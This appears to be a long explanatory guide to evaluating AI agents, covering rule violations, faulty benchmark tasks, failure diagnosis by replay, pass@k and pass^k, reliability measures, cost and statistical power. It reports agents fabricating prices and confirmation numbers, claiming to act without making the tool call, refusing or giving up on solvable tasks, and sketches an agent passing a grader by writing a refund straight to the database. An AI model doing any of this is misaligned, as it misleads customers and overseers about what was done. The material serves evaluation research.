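About 27% of GPT-5's successes contained at least one violation, as did 78% of Mistral's successes on airline tasks. On retail tasks, Mistral had a higher ordinary success rate than Kimi but a lower one once violations were counted. Mistral often made up details such as prices and confirmation numbers. After a customer confirmed an action, GPT-5 often replied that it would carry it out but then did not make the tool call.

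GPT-5 was both a judge and one of the agents, which could have biased the results in its favour. The researchers reviewed all 131 successful airline conversations in which GPT-5 had reported violations, and confirmed between 94% and 95% for each model. False alarms therefore don't explain the differences between the models, but GPT-5 may still have missed more violations in its own conversations than in the others.

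The percentages also give every violation the same weight, whether it is a forbidden refund or a badly described rule, so a count of runs with violations means little without the list of rules that were checked. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes a run in which most of the violations were trivial. A customer with seven flight bookings asked an agent to find and cancel the duplicates. The agent cancelled the right two and received full marks. AgentPex, the researchers' own tool, flagged four subjective or overly polite phrases and four messages that combined text with a tool call, which the rules forbade. It also flagged the agent for not looking up the bookings again to confirm the cancellations. That check is sensible, but it came from a plan that AgentPex had generated for the task, so this part of the grading is somewhat rigid, like grading against a fixed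 path.

### Faulty tasks and shortcuts

When a capable agent fails, the fault may lie in the task, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. After they repaired these tasks and released the result as version 2.1, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points. The ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 between the two versions. A faulty benchmark can therefore separate strong agents from weak ones while misstating how much they can do. Even with such a high correlation, two closely matched agents could change places.

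Anthropic's examples show how small such faults can be. A Terminal-Bench task might ask for a script without specifying where to save it, while the tests look in one particular place. Some of METR's tasks told the agent to reach a certain score, but the grader required a higher one, so models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results. One problem was that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The model scored 95% after corrections and a move to a less restrictive scaffold, so the grading faults may not account for the whole difference.

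Faults can also make scores too high. Gorinova and colleagues cite a study of SWE-bench in which 7.8% of the repairs that had counted as successes failed the developers' tests. They cite another 2024 analysis, which reports that the problem description often gave the solution away.

An agent can also pass the grader's check without completing the task. If the shop's agent can write to the database directly, it could enter a $40 refund there without calling the refund tool. The database check would pass, but no money would reach Dana's card. The tester could prevent this by denying the agent write access to the database, or detect it by also checking the payment company's records.

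Testers can catch many faulty tasks before they distort a comparison. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution that passes all the graders, which proves that the task is solvable. It also says a task is probably broken if a frontier model fails it every time over many runs.

### What a pass rate leaves out

The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* gives four reasons to read trajectories. A pass rate shows how often an agent fails but not why. Two agents with similar pass rates can differ in safety, for example if one misreports its progress. The pass rate also doesn't show whether better tools or instructions would let the model solve more tasks. Finally, bugs in the test may have lowered the rate.

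The institute tried this on 6,390 trajectories from nine models and 71 cybersecurity tasks. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy filter in 30%. Several often gave up on difficult tasks, and about 30% of their messages were statements like "The task can't be solved with the information provided". Two agents made tool calls in fewer than half of their turns, though their instructions required one in every turn. With only an average pass rate, all of this would have been counted as inability to solve the tasks.

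Many of these trajectories were as long as a novel, so people can read only a sample. They will learn most if they know which runs and steps to look at first.

### From a score to a repair

Gorinova and colleagues agree that whole-task scores reflect real use, but they object to relying on them alone because the scores give developers too little help. A single run can take hours and yields little information. If one component of a complex system is faulty, the score will reflect the failure, but developers may not be able to tell which component to fix. They then have to change or remove components one at a time and repeat the slow test after each change. Software engineers avoid this by testing parts of a program separately as well as testing the whole, and Gorinova and colleagues want the same for agents.

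The objection is right about the score, but a tester also has the trajectory of each run. *How do I evaluate agentic workflows?* recommends using it in two stages. The tester first scores whole tasks and notes the first thing that went wrong in each failed run. The tester then scores the individual steps of the tasks that fail most often, checking, for example, whether the agent picked the right tool, supplied complete arguments and reacted sensibly to errors.

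The guide also suggests a table that counts failures by the last step that went right and the first that went wrong. In its example, which includes a system that writes database queries, 12 failures occurred between writing a query and executing it, and only 2 between another pair of steps. If the shop had 40 failed refunds, such a table might show that 25 of them first went wrong when the agent opened an order. The developers could then write component tests for that call, using contexts from the failed runs so that the test inputs match the real ones. They would also know not to spend much time on a step that does badly in isolation but rarely causes a run to fail.

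Whole-task runs remain slow and expensive under this practice, and the table is only as accurate as the diagnosis of each failure. Diagnosis is easy for Dana's five calls. It is harder in a run of 66 steps, where the agent may have soon corrected its first mistake, and the mistake that caused the failure may look harmless.

### Rerunning a failure with one step changed

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failed run into a success. If a run contains several decisive mistakes, they count the earliest. Because agents vary from run to run, one successful rerun can't establish that a mistake was decisive. A tester can instead compare success rates:

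1. Read the trajectory from the start and find the first action that was wrong, given what the agent knew at the time.
2. Restore the environment and the agent's context to the moment before that action. Canale and Soulis do this by repeating all the earlier actions and confirming that every response is identical to the recorded one.
3. Replace the action with a corrected one and let the same agent finish the task. Repeat this several times from the same saved state.
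4. Return to that state, repeat the original action instead, and let the agent finish equally often.

The effect of the correction is

success rate after the corrected action − success rate after the original action

Suppose a tester suspects that a run failed because call 2 opened last year's order for Dana. The tester restores the state as it was after call 1 and opens order 4417 instead, and the agent succeeds in five of five continuations. When the tester opens last year's order again, the agent notices the date and recovers in one of five. The correction therefore raises the success rate by 80 percentage points. If the difference were close to zero, the tester would move on to the next suspicious action.

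The continuations from the original action are needed as a comparison because agents often recover on a second attempt. When Canale and Soulis repeated the agent's own action at a random step, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded even though nothing had been corrected. Without the comparison, they could have attributed such successes to a correction that had no effect.

They used this method to test how well 13 language models diagnose failures. Each model saw a failed run and could replace one action, after which the original agent continued the run five times. In one run of 44 steps, the agent had failed to send a customer a complete email about compensation. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, which raised successes from one in five to four or five. Two others had the agent look up a particular order at step 34, which raised successes from zero to three. One changed the amount of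 a refund at step 42, and successes fell from three to zero. A failure can therefore have more than one workable repair, and a wrong diagnosis can make the result worse. With only five continuations with and without each change, a difference of one or two successes may be luck.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) presents a variant that doesn't require a corrected action. The agent chooses again at one step, and the tester measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. If either of two mistakes is enough to spoil the run, correcting only one doesn't change the outcome. For such cases the method uses Shapley values, which average the effect of changing a step over all possible orders of changing the steps.

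Reruns require an environment that the tester can restore, which rules out most tasks on live websites. Some failures also have no clear point at which they became inevitable. Naagarajan and Streif searched their 596 failed τ-bench runs for an action that made the correct outcome impossible, and found one in only 66. In most of the others, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while the task was still possible. If the shop's agent transfers Dana to a colleague after call 2, she can still get her refund. The transfer could nevertheless be decisive under Zhang and colleagues' definition, because a better action in its place might have saved the run. Whether a failure has a decisive step can therefore depend on the definition.

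### Naming the failing step automatically

Diagnosing failed runs by hand is slow. Zhang and colleagues had three experts label the decisive step in 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. This took about 84 hours in total, and each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of the labels. When the researchers gave the runs to language models, the best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

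Failures are hard to locate partly because later steps often look worse than the mistake that caused them. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this downstream contamination. In one of its examples, a wrong click at step 12 takes the agent to an irrelevant web page, and the agent's mistakes while trying to recover are more obvious than the click. In the shop, refusing Dana's refund looks like the blunder because the earlier step that caused it, opening last year's order, looks like a routine lookup.

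*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the best 2026 result on Zhang and colleagues' data among the methods covered here. Its method first maps which earlier results each step uses. It then looks for suspicious steps and traces where their errors came from and what they affected. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, overlooked an entry at step 16 and reported a wrong count at step 19. The method traced the error back to step 16. The table compares this method with a plain judge, which reads the whole run in a single call. Both use GLM-5.2.

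| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 62.5% | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% |

DeFA named the exact step about three times as often as the plain judge. Most of that advantage disappears if answers may be one step off, and with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the plain judge was slightly ahead when answers could be up to three steps off. *AgentAtlas* (2026) suggests that similar gaps in its own results arise because some models name the step where an error became visible, while the labels name the decision that caused it. For a developer who will read the neighbouring steps anyway, the plain judge may be nearly as useful.

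Deng and colleagues also report 80.3% exact accuracy on 300 runs from a newer collection, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), its creators inserted an error into each of thousands of successful runs and kept the ones that then failed. The cause of each failure is therefore known, but inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested a simple classifier that scores each step using only the words in that step. It found the inserted error in all 311 runs of one system in the collection and in 95.2% of the 3,276 runs of another. The 80.3% figure thus probably overstates accuracy on ordinary failures.

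Labels for the decisive step in a failed run can also be predictable from the step's position. In the failures that Naagarajan and Streif examined, a rule that always names the last step matched the label 67% to 96% of the time without reading the run. On failures whose decisive step a replay could confirm, the same rule did little better than chance. They propose reporting how much a method improves on the best rule that uses only position.

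Judging each call separately can help with long runs. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to look for every error, decisive or not, in runs on GAIA. When the model read a whole run at once, 29% of the errors it reported were in a place that human annotators had marked. In a framework that examined each call and tool use separately, 82% were. This measure doesn't penalise missed errors. The researchers work for Deepchecks, which developed the framework. They also found inconsistent labels in the data. For the same malformed tool call, annotators had blamed the tool in two steps and the model in the next two.

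Canale and Soulis score each diagnosis by whether it repairs the run, which requires no labels. On 62 failures that the agents tended to repeat, the best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, and five of the runs were not repaired by any model. The differences between the 13 models were too small to rank them. Agreement with other models about where a run went wrong is weak evidence that a model knows how to fix it. GPT-6 Astra picked the step that most other models picked more often than any other model did, but it came only eighth in repairs.

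Individual diagnoses are also unstable. When Canale and Soulis asked GPT-6 Luna about the same failures twice, it chose the same step only 74% of the time. These random errors partly cancel out in a table of many failures, but downstream contamination doesn't, because it always shifts blame towards later steps. A developer at the shop who relied on such a table might keep rewriting the instructions for refusing refunds while the agent went on opening the wrong order. Restoring a few failed runs and correcting the suspected step would reveal the misdiagnosis early.

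## Measures of success, consistency and cost

After grading every run, the tester has to combine the grades into a score. If the shop's agent attempts Dana's request ten times and succeeds seven times, its success rate is 70%. But the shop may care more about the chance of at least one success in three attempts, or of three successes in a row. Two agents with the same success rate can differ greatly on both of these chances.

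### Calculating pass@k and pass^k

If an agent succeeds in c of m runs of a task, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(a, b) is the binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose b things from a. It is zero if b is larger than a. C(m, k) is the number of groups of k runs, C(m − c, k) is the number of those groups that contain only failures, and C(c, k) is the number that contain only successes. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

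For Dana's request, with m = 10, c = 7 and k = 3, there are 120 possible groups of three runs. One group contains only failures, and 35 contain only successes. So pass@3 is 1 − 1/120, or 99.2%, and pass^3 is 35/120, or 29.2%.

Counting groups of three runs gives unbiased estimates of pass@3 and pass^3, because any three of the ten runs are a fair sample of three runs. This method requires at least k runs of each task. Substituting the observed 70% for p in 1 − (1 − p)³ and p³ instead gives 97.3% for pass@3 and 34.3% for pass^3. Over many sets of ten runs, this substitution would on average underestimate pass@3 and overestimate pass^3.

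### Retries and repeat customers

pass@k suits work in which someone can check the attempts and throw away the failures at little cost. A developer can have an agent write five versions of a bug fix, run a good set of tests on each and keep one that passes. pass^k suits work in which every attempt counts. If five customers write in with Dana's problem, pass^5 is the chance that all of them get the right refund. The average share of customers who do is still pass@1.

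In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish agents whose work a person reviews from agents whose actions take effect directly. In their example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise the successful run. If the developer has five bug fixes and no way to tell which of them work, picking one at random succeeds with probability pass@1, however high pass@5 is. The agent's own confidence is often a poor guide. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents after each run to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. On τ-bench, most models' ratings were no better than chance at separating successes from failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

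Attempts can also have effects that can't be undone. If an agent refunds the wrong order on its first attempt and the right one on its second, the task counts as solved under pass@2 even though the shop has paid two refunds.

### Why pass@1 does not determine the others

If one agent has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt, and another always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, both have a pass@1 of 50%. The first agent has a pass@5 of 97% and a pass^5 of 3%, while the second has 50% on both.

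Bjarnason and colleagues ran each coding agent ten times, and the agents fall between these extremes. The predictions in the table assume that all tasks are equally hard for the agent.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5, predicted | pass@5, observed | pass^5, predicted | pass^5, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 88% | 52.9% | 0.5% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 on nano-agent | 63.5% | 99% | 76.2% | 10% | 49.1% |

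For DeepSWE-preview, the predictions are 1 − 0.656⁵ and 0.344⁵. They miss by so much because the tasks differ. A simple mixture reproduces the observed values almost exactly. Suppose the agent always solves 14% of the tasks, never solves 46%, and solves each of the remaining 40% with a probability of 51%. Then

pass@1 = 0.14 + 0.40 × 0.51 = 34.4%

pass@5 = 0.14 + 0.40 × (1 − 0.49⁵) = 52.9%

pass^5 = 0.14 + 0.40 × 0.51⁵ = 15.4%

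The mixture also implies a standard deviation of 1.4 points between runs, close to the 1.5 that Bjarnason and colleagues measured. The real success rates surely don't fall into three neat groups, and other mixtures would fit about as well. But any good fit must include many tasks that the agent nearly always fails, where retries help little, and a fair number that it nearly always solves, where requiring success on every run barely lowers the score.

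Devstral-2 on R2E-Gym at temperature 0 had a pass@1 of 35.4%, almost the same as DeepSWE-preview. With five attempts, its score rose by 24.9 points to about 60%, while DeepSWE-preview's rose by 18.5 points. A developer who can test every attempt would therefore have reason to prefer Devstral-2, but the single-run scores barely show this.

### Twelve measures of reliability

pass@k and pass^k describe only how often runs succeed. An agent can also vary in how it works, or fail when a customer words a request differently. Rabanser and colleagues took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defined twelve measures for them. Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

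| Dimension | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome in repeated runs; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar use of resources |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail; when data formats and tool interfaces change; when the instructions are paraphrased |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation; mildness of the violations that occur |

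Outcome consistency starts from p̂, the share of runs of a task that succeed:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

It is 1 if all runs of every task agree and 0 if every task splits evenly between success and failure.

Two measures compare trajectories in pairs:

consistency of mix = 1 − average Jensen–Shannon divergence

consistency of order = 1 − average (edit distance / length of the longer run)

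The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 when two runs use each type of action in the same proportions and rises to 1 when they have no type in common. The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence of actions into the other. Suppose a coding agent reads the code, runs the tests, edits the code and runs the tests again. In a second run, it runs the tests before reading the code but otherwise does the same. Both runs have the same mix of actions, so the divergence is 0 and the mix scores 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions in four actions, so the order scores 0.5. According to the project's *Methodology* page, these comparisons include only successful runs, since failed runs may differ for unrelated reasons.

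Resource consistency uses the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

resource consistency = exp(−average CV)

The average covers resources such as money, time and number of calls. If a refund costs $0.20 on average with a standard deviation of $0.10, the coefficient of variation (CV) is 0.5, and a score based on cost alone would be 0.61.

The robustness measures divide accuracy under changed conditions by normal accuracy, with a cap at 1. The predictability measures compare an agent's stated confidence with its results. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it states 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it states higher confidence on the tasks it solves than on those it fails. An agent that states 70% confidence every time and solves 70% of its tasks is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings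 are useless for deciding which results to check. The Brier score combines both properties and is calculated as 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result (1 for success, 0 for failure).

Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. It excludes safety because an average could hide rare but severe harm.

### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 165 validation questions of GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, after excluding 24 airline tasks with known errors. Each agent ran every task five times. In further runs, they paraphrased instructions, injected tool faults and altered data formats.

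Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The researchers maintain a public dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where accuracy averaged over both benchmarks ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. These ranges exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because an agent can fail most tasks and still score high on robustness and moderately on consistency. Comparisons between successive models are better evidence. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

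In late November 2026, the dashboard still listed the same 15 models. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so the finding may not hold for models released since May.

Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Agents also tended to repeat the same mix of actions in a different order. Across the 15 agents, the dashboard's scores average 0.84 for mix and 0.70 for order. Some gap is inevitable, since two runs with the same order always have the same mix.

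Paraphrases did more damage than tool faults, which the researchers call counterintuitive. The average score was 0.86 for robustness to paraphrases and 0.97 for robustness to faults. But the fault test was mild. According to the paper's pseudocode, the test software injects a fault into 20% of calls and then makes up to three attempts to recover, which succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent therefore sees a fault in only

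0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1%

of calls. In a run of ten calls, the chance of seeing any fault is about 19%. Even if every such fault ruined the run, the agent would keep 81% of its normal accuracy.

*Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite pattern with harsher changes to the environment. Under paraphrases and similar rewording, pass-or-fail results agreed between runs 75% to 90% of the time. But when agents had to fetch a software bug's description from a simulated issue tracker instead of reading it in the prompt, Kimi K2's accuracy fell to 25%. On a function-calling benchmark, its accuracy fell to 0.1% when the required data format was XML instead of the more usual JSON, because the model produced malformed XML. Whether wording or environment matters more therefore depends heavily on which changes the tester chooses.

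Calibration improved in recent models, while discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Safety also improved. According to the dashboard, Claude 3 Haiku broke no rule on 36% of τ-bench tasks, and the newer GPT-5.5 broke none on 94%. The most common violation across all models was refunding or charging the wrong amount.

### The consistency of constant failure

With five runs per task, outcome consistency can take only three values.

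| Successes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1 |

An agent that fails every run of every task gets a perfect consistency score of 1, since its success rate is 0 and (2 × 0 − 1)² = 1. An agent that solves every task four times out of five gets 0.36. Rabanser and colleagues designed the score this way to measure consistency separately from capability. An agent that always fails the same known tasks is also easier to manage than one that fails at random, since its operator can send those tasks to people.

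The formula can still mislead when it is used to compare weak agents with strong ones, because a weak agent can score higher on consistency without being the better choice. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku solved only 12.9% of the questions but had an outcome consistency of 0.84, according to the dashboard's *Benchmark* page. GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 62.8% but an outcome consistency of only 0.60, according to the page on *Agent* GPT-5.5.

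Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models look less consistent because they have more ways to solve a task, so their runs differ more. Smaller models may also score well on consistency because they fail many tasks every time. The researchers think constant failure is why some models became more consistent on GAIA's harder questions. pass^k avoids this problem because an agent that always fails a task scores 0.

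The score also depends on the number of runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, and its expected score is 0.2. With ten runs it would be 0.1. In general, the expected score of a task with success probability p is too high by 4p(1 − p) / K, where K is the number of runs, so scores from different numbers of runs are not comparable. Nor are scores from the paper's early preprint, because its formula gave 0 to every task whose runs did not all agree.

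### Limits and objections

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that they tested only one scaffold on each. They used a language model to judge safety. Other researchers might reasonably choose different measures.

They also set the temperature to 0 where they could, which they think may make agents look more reliable than at the settings that give the best accuracy. The effect on outcomes may be small, since Bjarnason and colleagues found no sign of steadier scores at temperature 0. A bigger concern is that temperature could explain some of the differences in how closely trajectories matched, because reasoning models don't let users set it and so ran at their default settings.

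Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the system's operating conditions, and evidence from the exact configuration in use. By that standard, a reliability score of 0.87 on two benchmarks is useful for comparing agents, but a shop would need much more than that score before relying on one. Rabanser and colleagues largely agree. They call their measures a working operationalization and explain that nobody can yet specify an agent's operating conditions as precisely as an aircraft's.

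Reliability is worth measuring separately from accuracy unless agents succeed almost every time. An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, and an agent with accuracy a can't have an outcome consistency below (2a − 1)². At 99% accuracy that minimum is 0.96, so measuring consistency separately adds little. At 80% accuracy it is 0.36, so two equally accurate agents can differ widely in consistency. The best accuracy on the dashboard's GAIA page is 79.2%, and Rabanser and colleagues expect new and harder benchmarks to keep agents well below perfect scores. High accuracy on one wording of each task also doesn't show that an agent will succeed when the task is reworded.

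The other objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool should produce different ideas each time, and an agent that can take several routes may cope better with an unexpected obstacle. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and suggest leaving out measures that don't fit the use. Trajectory consistency seems the easiest to give up. An auditor may want every refund to follow the same steps, but Dana doesn't care whether the agent looked up her card before or after her address. Even inconsistent outcomes can be useful to a developer who tests every attempt, because retrying helps only if the agent sometimes solves the task.

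### Cost and time per solved task

An agent can also raise its score by spending more on each task. A simple way to take this into account is

cost per solved task = total cost of all runs / number of tasks solved

The same formula also gives the time per solved test. In May 2026, Vals AI's *GPT 5.5* page scored the model at 67.6% on the company's combined index, with an average of $4.81 and 1,056 seconds per test. Treating the score as the share of tests solved gives about $7.11 and 26 minutes per solved test.

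The price per token can be a poor guide to total cost. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that GPT-5.5 cost roughly twice as much per token as GPT-5.4. But it used about 40% fewer tokens on a set of benchmarks, so running them cost only about 20% more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*. Providers also often charge less for text that their servers have already processed. The costs on Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard leave out these discounts, so they may overstate what a company would pay.

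The average cost per solved task also understates the cost of solving more tasks by retrying. Giving DeepSWE-preview one attempt at each of 100 tasks takes 100 runs and solves about 34 tasks. Five attempts at each take 500 runs and solve about 53. The average rises from 2.9 runs per solved task to 9.5, but each additional solved task takes about 22 runs. If the developer stops retrying each task after its first success, the mixture from earlier implies about 320 runs in total, or 12 for each additional solved task. Most of those runs go to tasks the agent never solves. Running the attempts in parallel would save time but lose the savings from stopping early.

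Costs can also vary widely around the average. On GAIA, most models' resource use became less predictable on harder questions, and the Gemini models and many Claude models took far more actions. A company with a fixed budget or a time limit needs to know how much the worst runs cost or how long they take, as well as the averages.

### What a combined score hides

Combining all the measures into one score makes agents easy to rank, but very different agents can get the same score. The table shows four agents on GAIA.

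| Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25.7% | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 76.2% | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 73.3% | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| 79.2% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

The first two agents have the same overall reliability, although one solves three times as many questions as the other. The last two are similarly accurate, but the 73.3% agent is more consistent across runs and the 79.2% agent scores higher on predictability. Predictability here is the Brier score, which combines calibration and discrimination. On discrimination alone, the 79.2% agent does worse, at 0.57 against 0.63. A company that checks low-confidence results by hand might therefore prefer the 73.3% agent's confidence ratings, even though the two agents' overall scores are equal.

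The safety score has the same weakness because it combines how often violations occur with how severe they are. An agent that commits a violation of the highest severity on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation on 4%.

Adding accuracy and cost to the same number would require a decision about what a failure costs. Suppose the shop can choose between an agent that handles 80% of refunds correctly at $0.20 per run and one that handles 90% correctly at $1.00. Per solved task, the cheaper agent costs $0.25 and the better one $1.11. But if a member of staff has to repair every failure at a cost of $10, the average cost per customer is

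0.20 + 0.20 × 10 = $2.20 with the cheaper agent

1.00 + 0.10 × 10 = $2.00 with the better agent

The better agent is worth its price whenever a failure costs more than $8. Combining accuracy and cost into a single score implicitly sets a cost for each failure, which may be far from what a failure costs this shop.

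## How many tasks and runs an evaluation needs

Suppose the shop tests two agents on 500 old refund requests, and one scores two points higher. That agent may be better, it may have had a lucky run, or these 500 requests may happen to suit it. More runs per request reduce only the effect of lucky runs, while more requests reduce both kinds of luck. How many requests and runs the shop needs therefore depends on what it wants to conclude.

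### Task variance and run variance

Suppose a tester runs each of N tasks r times. If the tasks are a random sample of some larger kind of task, and the runs are independent, the variance of the mean score is

Var(score) = V_task / N + V_run / (N × r)

V_task is the variance of the success probabilities pᵢ across tasks, and V_run is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Extra runs shrink only the V_run term. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) proposed analysing language model tests this way when few of them reported error bars.

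DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym averaged 34.4% across 500 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. V_run is 500 × 0.015², or 0.1125. The total variance of a single result is 0.344 × 0.656, or 0.2257, which leaves 0.1132 for V_task. The table gives the resulting standard errors in percentage points. A standard error is the standard deviation of the score over many repeats of the whole measurement, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score.

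| Runs per task | Standard error for new tasks of this kind | Standard error for these 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Unlimited | 1.5 | 0 |

The last column is enough for a developer who wants to know whether a new version of the agent does better on SWE-bench Verified itself. A company that wants to know how well the agent would fix other bugs needs the middle column. Even those figures are too small for the company's purpose, because bugs from a few public Python projects are not a random sample of its own bugs. Neither column includes the effect of the choice of scaffold, which can also change the score.

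In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST published guidance on this distinction, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It separates "benchmark accuracy", which is accuracy on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST opened a companion draft for comment until the end of March. That draft covers agents as well as language models.

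A common mistake is to treat all the runs as independent results. Ten runs of 500 tasks would then count as 5,000 results with a standard error of 0.7 points, which is too small for estimating performance on new tasks and too large for estimating it on the same 500. One of the formulas that Mustahsan and colleagues recommend treats runs this way, although the intervals they report are too wide to have come from it. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the error on 99 programming problems, which 16 models attempted five times with each of two prompts. Intervals that treated all runs as independent were typically about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the same problems. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in the ranking were too close to separate.

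Unlimited runs would have narrowed the median model's interval for new problems by only 14%, compared with 29% for DeepSWE-preview in the example above. The models got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems, so more runs could remove little variance. Each run was a single answer at a low temperature, and agents may well vary more.

Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for more runs, even when it makes results repeatable. In Miller's example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. V_task is then 1/12 and V_run is 1/6. At temperature 0, the model always gets the same half of the questions right, so V_run falls to zero but V_task rises to 1/4. The total for a single run is still 1/4, and the tester can no longer reduce it by repeating the questions.

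### Runs needed to detect a difference

To compare two agents on a fixed set of tasks, suppose each completes the whole test n times and its score has a standard deviation of s between runs. Each agent's average has a variance of s²/n, so the difference between the averages has a standard error of

s × √(2 / n)

The tester declares a difference if it exceeds z_a standard errors, where z_a is 1.96 for a two-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate. To detect a true difference d with a probability of 80% (the test's power), d must exceed that threshold by a further z_b = 0.84 standard errors. The requirement is therefore

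d = (z_a + z_b) × s × √(2 / n)

which gives

n = 2 (z_a + z_b)² s² / d²

With s = 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain requires 15.7 × 2.25 / 4 = 8.8 runs of each agent, rounded up to 9. Detecting a 1-point gain requires 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated the figures below for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in their experiments.

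| Gain to detect | s = 0.7 points | s = 1.5 points | s = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

By the same formula, comparing one run against one run at s = 1.5 can reliably detect only differences of about six points or more. To detect a 2-point gain, raising the power from 80% to 95% increases the number of runs needed from 9 to 15.

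These numbers cover run variance only. Nine runs can show that one agent is better on these 500 tasks, but not that it would be better on another 500. The formula also needs a value for s, and the standard deviation of two or three total scores is a very rough estimate. Results on the individual tasks give a better one. V_run is half the share of tasks on which two runs disagree, and s is √(V_run / N).

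### Comparing agents on the same tasks

Agents tend to find the same tasks hard. If both attempt the same 500 tasks, a difficult selection lowers both scores, and much of the effect disappears from the difference between them. A paired comparison makes use of this by calculating the difference on each task and then averaging. The variance of the average difference is

(V_diff + V_run,A / r + V_run,B / r) / N

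where V_diff is the variance, across tasks, of the difference between the two agents' success probabilities. If the agents have the same V_task, and their success probabilities have a correlation of c, V_diff is 2 × V_task × (1 − c).

If two agents each have the variances of DeepSWE-preview and c is 0.8, the standard errors of the difference for new tasks, in points, are as follows.

| Runs per task | Different tasks for each agent | Same tasks |
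|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Unlimited | 2.1 | 1.0 |

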